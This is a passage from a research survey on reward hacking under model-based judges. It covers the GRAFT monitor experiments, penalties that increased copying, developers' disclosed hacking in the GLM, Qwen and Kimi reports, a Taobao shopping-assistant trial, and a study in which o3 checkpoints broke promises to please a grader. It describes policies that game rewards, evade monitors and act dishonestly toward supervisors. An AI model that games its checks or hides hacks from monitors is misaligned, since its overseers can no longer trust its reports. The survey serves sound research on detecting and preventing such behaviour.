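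5. After training, the researchers delete the forget set.

Because the monitor never changes the reward in the main version, the policy gains nothing by hiding from it.

The main test used Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic puzzle. The policy returns a solution along with the code that tests it, and earns full reward if the solution passes that test, so it can cheat by tampering with either one. The monitor detected one form of tampering and missed two others. When the researchers penalized flagged outputs, the policy stopped using the detectable form and used an undetected one in about 26% of its outputs, so a developer who trusted the monitor would have wrongly concluded that the policy was not cheating.

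With GRAFT, the policy used the detectable hack in up to 38% of its outputs during training. After the researchers deleted the forget set, hacking of every kind fell to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzle with no opportunity to cheat, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When both sets learned from every output, deleting one still left a hacking rate of about 22%, so most of the benefit came from separating the updates.

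Ward and colleagues suggest one reason why the undetected hacks never spread. If the policy already earns full reward from a hack that the monitor recognizes, a hidden hack earns no more. The same process can backfire, because if every output becomes a hack, training has no honest answers left to reinforce.

They also trained a small model, with 135 million parameters, on six toy tasks. In one, the policy answers questions such as what color a banana is, and earns a small bonus for using any of four emphatic words. The monitor detects only three of them, and when flagged outputs were penalized, the policy settled on the fourth. Across the six tasks, GRAFT hacked less than the other methods, but it often performed worse on the task itself than a penalty did. The researchers had no separate safe task, so they trained the retain set on the same task, with a penalty for flagged outputs. Without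 this training, performance on two tasks fell to nearly zero.

A larger experiment with Qwen3-32B used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. The model learned from recordings of other models doing programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained hacks, and the monitor had flagged a fifth of those. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did, while a model trained only on honest recordings cheated about 30% of the time. Without that instruction, cheating rates were low for nearly all the methods, and GRAFT showed no clear benefit.

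These results are promising, but they don't yet cover a policy that fools its judge. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the monitors were simple rules, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which penalties fail. They don't know how often penalties fail in practice. They also had to make Qwen3-8B hack in about 5% of its outputs before the main test.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) keeps the penalties but changes them during training. Its method, Dynalize, looks for new hacking behaviors, adds a penalty for each and drops penalties that the policy no longer triggers. A judge applies the current list to every output. The paper reports better performance than training on the reward model alone. Changing the list gives the policy less time to settle on one blind spot, but the judge can still have blind spots.

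### Penalties that increased copying

A penalty can also make the original problem worse. *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) studied systems that retrieve passages from documents and use them to write an answer. Judges often rate such answers for faithfulness, meaning whether the passages support them. A policy can score well by copying a passage word for word, even if the passage doesn't answer the question.

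Nagori trained policies on easily computed measures of word overlap, as proxies for the judges' criteria, instead of on the judges' verdicts. To discourage gaming, Nagori tested a format penalty and a fix called cleaning, in every combination and with six random seeds. The copying rate was 0.99 with the format penalty and 0.27 with cleaning alone.

The penalty was saturating, meaning that it stopped growing beyond a certain point. GRPO may help explain why it didn't work as intended, since a penalty shared equally by a whole group cancels out, but that wouldn't explain why copying increased.

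On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, the trained policies answered 21% correctly in their own words, compared with 51% for the base model. A judge of faithfulness would still have rated the copied text highly. The harm depended on what the copying replaced. When the policy stated its answer first and then copied a passage, the response still contained the answer, followed by a lot of useless text. Another behavior, repeating the question, didn't reduce accuracy.

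*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found a similar problem with other penalties. Penalizing copying directly made the model decline most questions. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model kept copying at its starting level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier. The paper's own method rewards supported sentences that the model wrote itself. Two judges rated its answers above those from every other training method, but only about level with the untrained model's.

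### Applying these methods to images

All the experiments above used text. Other teams have tried different remedies on multimodal models, such as ArtifactReward's check for visible flaws and RLR3's limits on what the grader sees.

Exposure should be fairly easy to adapt to captions. A developer could sample captions of the kayaker photograph from the starting policy, count those that invent a detail, and measure how often the judge accepts them. If 10% of captions invent a detail and the judge accepts half of those, a step with 256 outputs would reward about 13 captions with invented details. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation in their main runs at exposures as low as 1.92. But if the judge accepts 80% of accurate captions, inventing a detail lowers the expected reward, and training should discourage it. The danger is greater with photographs that the policy can't describe well, because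 the judge often rejects its captions even when they invent nothing.

Invented details are harder to count than the patterns in the text study, because a person or another vision model has to find them. For an image generator, a developer would have to measure how the judge's score changes with saturation and brightness instead of counting patterns. Software that measures saturation could also serve as GRAFT's monitor.

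## Developers' reports on judges in use

Most of the experiments so far trained small research models. Companies that release multimodal models also describe their rewards in technical reports, though more briefly. Three of these reports cover models with open weights: *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) from Zhipu AI, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) from Alibaba and *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) from Moonshot AI. All three companies use fixed checks where a task allows them and judges for much of the rest.

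| Report | Tasks with fixed checks | Tasks with a judge | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* | Locating objects, reading text, numerical answers | Long documents, answers with physical units, wording that doesn't match exactly | The policy's final answer and a reference answer |
| *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* | Mathematics, code, logic, locating objects, puzzles | Open-ended requests | The response and a reference; the image only if the judge is multimodal |
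| *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | Reasoning, locating and outlining objects, reading text, counting | General requests, work by agents, some visual puzzles | Rubrics; the description of the rewards doesn't mention the image |

Many of the fixed checks give partial credit. For reading text in an image, the GLM team uses

reward = 1 − (character edits needed / length of the longer text)

If a sign beside the kayaker reads "KAYAK HIRE" and the policy writes "KAYAK HIKE", one of the ten characters is wrong, so the reward is 0.9. The right check depends on the task. The GLM team points out that "43" and "43.0" are the same answer in mathematics but not when the task is to copy the text on a sign.

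### Judges with an answer key

Much of the judging in these reports consists of comparing the policy's answer with a reference answer. For many questions about images, the GLM team first looks for an exact match and uses a language model to judge the answer only if it doesn't find one.

The Qwen judge is either Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which can process images, or Qwen3, which can't. The report doesn't specify which scores which tasks. A judge without the image depends entirely on the reference. If the reference caption for the kayaker photograph doesn't mention the paddle, the judge can't check whether "an orange paddle" is correct or invented. Moonshot uses a text model, Kimi K2, to check some visual puzzles, and *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes using another text model, gpt-oss-120b, to check answers on visual tasks. RLR3 also withholds the image from its grader, but as a deliberate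 safeguard.

In *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a report on a text model, ByteDance's researchers compared a checker that answers yes or no with one that reasons first. Both were right on more than 98% of their training examples, but on a test set labeled by people, the first scored 82.7% and the second 99.3%. The researchers also say that detailed reasoning makes the checker harder to hack. The accuracy figures can't establish that, since Lyu and colleagues found checkers with 98% accuracy that accepted nearly empty answers.

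The other comparison measures the effect on a policy. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) compares a model-based checker with a standard rule-based one for science and mathematics, using each to train an internal model for 450 steps. Results were 2.0% better on average with the model-based checker.

### Judges without an answer key

Developers differ in how they score responses when no reference answer is available. For the text models in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba used a prompted judge to score responses when there was a reference. For the most open-ended tasks, which had no reference, it used the older design, a scalar reward model trained on human preferences.

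Moonshot uses judges much more widely, to score chat, coding, search and the documents or other products that agents create, often in addition to a fixed check. The criteria include helpfulness, relevance, the right level of detail and visual appeal. To make reward hacking harder, the team wrote several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task. This could keep a policy from learning the quirks of one rubric, but if one model applies them all, it may make the same perceptual mistakes with each. The report includes no test of how well this safeguard works.

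The judge for Step 3.5 Flash writes out its reasoning and estimates how likely the policy's response is to beat a fixed reference response. During training, a second model called MetaRM lowers the judge's reward when the judge reaches the right verdict through flawed logic. Wang, Wang and colleagues also used the name MetaRM for the model they trained to reward sound critiques, so this kind of supervision has moved from research into a released text model.

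ByteDance built a simpler judge for a multimodal model in its Seed1.5 family. The judge compares the policy's answer with a reference in both orders, without writing any reasoning, and the probability it assigns to the policy's answer becomes the reward. The developers also remove the policy's reasoning before the judge sees the answer. They did this to let the policy reason more freely, but it should also prevent the problem that Cai and colleagues measured, in which a plausible explanation makes a judge more lenient. It wouldn't stop a policy from praising itself in the final answer.

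### Reward hacking that developers have disclosed

The GLM team gives the most detailed account of failure. In pilot runs, after more than 500 training steps, the policy learned to give vague answers that were true but gave no value. Some judges accepted them even though the question required a number.

In another run, the team used a carefully tuned checker for science and mathematics but poorly tuned ones for two groups of general image questions, one about single images and one about several. The policy earned more reward on the single-image questions without becoming more accurate, and it found shortcuts that repeatedly fooled the multi-image checker. After step 150, the science and mathematics reward stopped growing and scores on related benchmarks fell sharply, although nothing was wrong with that checker. The team attributes the collapse to the multi-image questions and concludes that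 any weak checker can ruin the whole run, but two checkers were weak, so the run doesn't isolate the cause. The result is still a useful warning for developers who train one policy on many tasks, because most of the experiments in earlier sections used only one or two tasks.

As safeguards, the team requires the policy to mark its final answer and sends only the marked text to the checker. It uses separate checking code for each type of task and recommends testing that code on typical outputs before training. It also turns multiple-choice questions into open questions, so that a guess is less likely to earn a reward.

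Alibaba's team found a different problem when it trained Qwen3-VL to use tools such as zooming in on an image. One judge scored the final answer and another scored the reasoning between tool calls. In early experiments, the policy learned to make a single tool call however hard the task was, because that was enough to get good scores from both judges. The developers added a third reward that compares the number of calls with a target that Qwen2.5-VL-72B sets in advance. The report gives no figures for the effect of this reward, and a policy could presumably meet the target with calls it doesn't need.

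Moonshot's clearest example of a reward encouraging unwanted behavior involves a bonus rather than a judge. Kimi K2.5 can divide a task among several agents, and a bonus for starting agents encouraged it to start many without dividing the work sensibly. The team added a bonus for finished subtasks and gradually reduced both to zero during training.

### What the reports leave out

These reports are good evidence that developers use judges to train released models, including on tasks where the judge may not see the image, but much weaker evidence that judges make those models better. When they describe their rewards, the GLM, Qwen and Kimi teams don't compare their policy with one trained with a scalar reward model or give false-positive rates for their judges. The finished model's high benchmark score could come from its data, its size or any of several training stages.

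The developers also choose what to disclose, so the GLM team's openness about failed runs doesn't mean that it had more of them than its competitors. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* omits details, which makes the work hard to check. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) concludes that Moonshot's public material on training groups of agents doesn't contain enough about the data, the optimizer or the effect of each component for others to reproduce the training. Practice may also have changed since these reports, as there are newer models, including those in *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

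### E-GenRM: a live test with shoppers

The studies in earlier sections often use another model to grade the trained policy, a weakness that a trial with real users avoids. In *E-GenRM*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a judge for the shopping assistant on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, and then tested the resulting assistant on the site. The judge reads the shopper's history, the current request, product information and two possible responses, all as text. The paper doesn't mention product images among the inputs.

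The preference labels come largely from shoppers' behavior. The researchers traced each purchase back through the searches and comparisons that led to it, an average of 162 events per purchase. A language model turned these events into conversations. If a shopper compared three jackets and bought the second, the preferred response fits that choice. For most steps, the language model then made a worse response by changing one thing, such as ignoring an earlier preference or getting a product fact wrong. Reviewers approved 94.2% of 500 sampled steps.

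For each request, the judge writes a list of weighted criteria, scores both responses on each and cites its evidence. A program adds up the weighted scores. The judge first learned from worked examples by GPT-5.6 Sol, then trained with GRPO on

reward = reward for the right verdict + 0.25 × average factual support

GPT-5.6 Sol also rated the factual support for each assessment as 0, 0.5 or 1. The verdict part uses a fixed check against the label, while most of the second part depends on another model's judgment.

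On 373 test decisions labeled by experts, the 27-billion-parameter judge was right 87.4% of the time, compared with 80.4% for the best baseline, Gemini 3.8 Flash with a rubric. But the judge could look up product information and reviews, and the baselines apparently couldn't. Without lookups, the judge scored 82.6%. That is eight more correct decisions than Gemini, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

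A scalar model trained from the same base on the same pairs scored 66.2%. The judge also received worked examples and factual feedback from GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sun and colleagues call the comparison controlled. The results for the 9-billion-parameter versions show how much that help matters.

| 9-billion-parameter model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scalar model | 57.9% |
| Judge trained on labels alone | 63.3% |
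| Judge trained on worked examples | 68.6% |
| After GRPO with factual feedback | 73.2% |
| Finished judge, after training on harder pairs | 78.8% |

Only about 5 of the 21 points between the first and last rows appear before the judge gets the extra supervision. The scalar baseline was also weak. An 8-billion-parameter scalar model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* scored 76.9% without any training on these shopping pairs. But the test is somewhat harder for judges because a verdict counts only if it is right in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25% for a judge, compared with 50% for a scalar model.

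The researchers then used the 27-billion-parameter judge to train Taobao's assistant, and compared the results with those from an expert-calibrated Gemini 3.8 Flash judge. The starting policy, tasks and number of updates were the same for both judges. GRPO training raised the assistant's overall score from 0.653 to 0.728 with E-GenRM and to 0.715 with the Gemini judge. Alibaba's own evaluation model produced these scores, so the small difference between the judges may partly reflect that model's biases.

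In the live trial, which lasted 14 days, the assistant trained with E-GenRM did better than the control version on the following measures.

| Measure | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Effective assistance | +1.39 percentage points | 0.043 |
| User satisfaction | +2.33 percentage points | 0.008 |
| Responses with product cards | +7.47 percentage points | 0.007 |
| Response time for the slowest 1% | −17.9% | Not given |

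The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good. The result for effective assistance is the least certain, and it would not meet the usual significance threshold after a standard correction for testing three measures.

Sun and colleagues don't describe the control version, which is the main gap in their report. If it was the assistant before this training, the trial shows that training with the judge helped, but a different judge or a scalar model might have helped as much. The faster responses could also explain some of the rise in satisfaction. Still, reward hacking alone would be unlikely to produce gains with actual shoppers. Two weeks is too short to show whether shoppers stayed satisfied with what they bought.

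### What o3 learned about its grader

Users can observe what a policy does but not why. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether a policy does a task well because people want it to or because it expects a reward. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run without safety training, not the o3 that OpenAI released.

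The two motives normally lead to the same behavior, so the researchers made them conflict. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained two copies of the same model on them. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while in the other's these preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party wants, not how AI models behave, so that the model can't just imitate an example. Putting this information in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might not believe it or might realize it was being tested.

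In one test, the model can finish a coding task only by breaking a promise it made to its supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A positive difference means the model sided with the grader against the leadership. The 87% is close to how often the later version broke its promise before it had read any documents, so the documents' main effect was to make it more honest when they described a grader that rewards honesty. Its honesty seems to have depended heavily on what it believed would be rewarded.

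The researchers also ran 14 coding evaluations with harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, later versions again sided more with the grader, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents put two other parties in conflict, such as users and the leadership, the results changed little over training. To check the method, the researchers trained copies of gpt-oss-120b to please a known party, and the method correctly identified that party.

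A model's written reasoning doesn't always show this behavior. On tests designed to bring it out, 30–32% of outputs from two versions of o3 included discussion of the grader, but 39–42% included actions aimed at it.

The study provides only indirect evidence about generative judges. The grader in the documents is an automated code grader for RLVR, not a judge that writes comparisons, and the tasks involve no images. The researchers didn't compare training with judges to training with fixed checks, so the results can't show which makes reward seeking more likely. The results do suggest that a policy can learn to act on its beliefs about a grader, even when that grader is supposed to check answers objectively. Such a policy could add detail to a caption because it expects the judge to reward detail, whether or not the photograph supports it. Researchers could test this with the same method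 by teaching a multimodal policy that its judge prefers long captions while its users prefer short ones.
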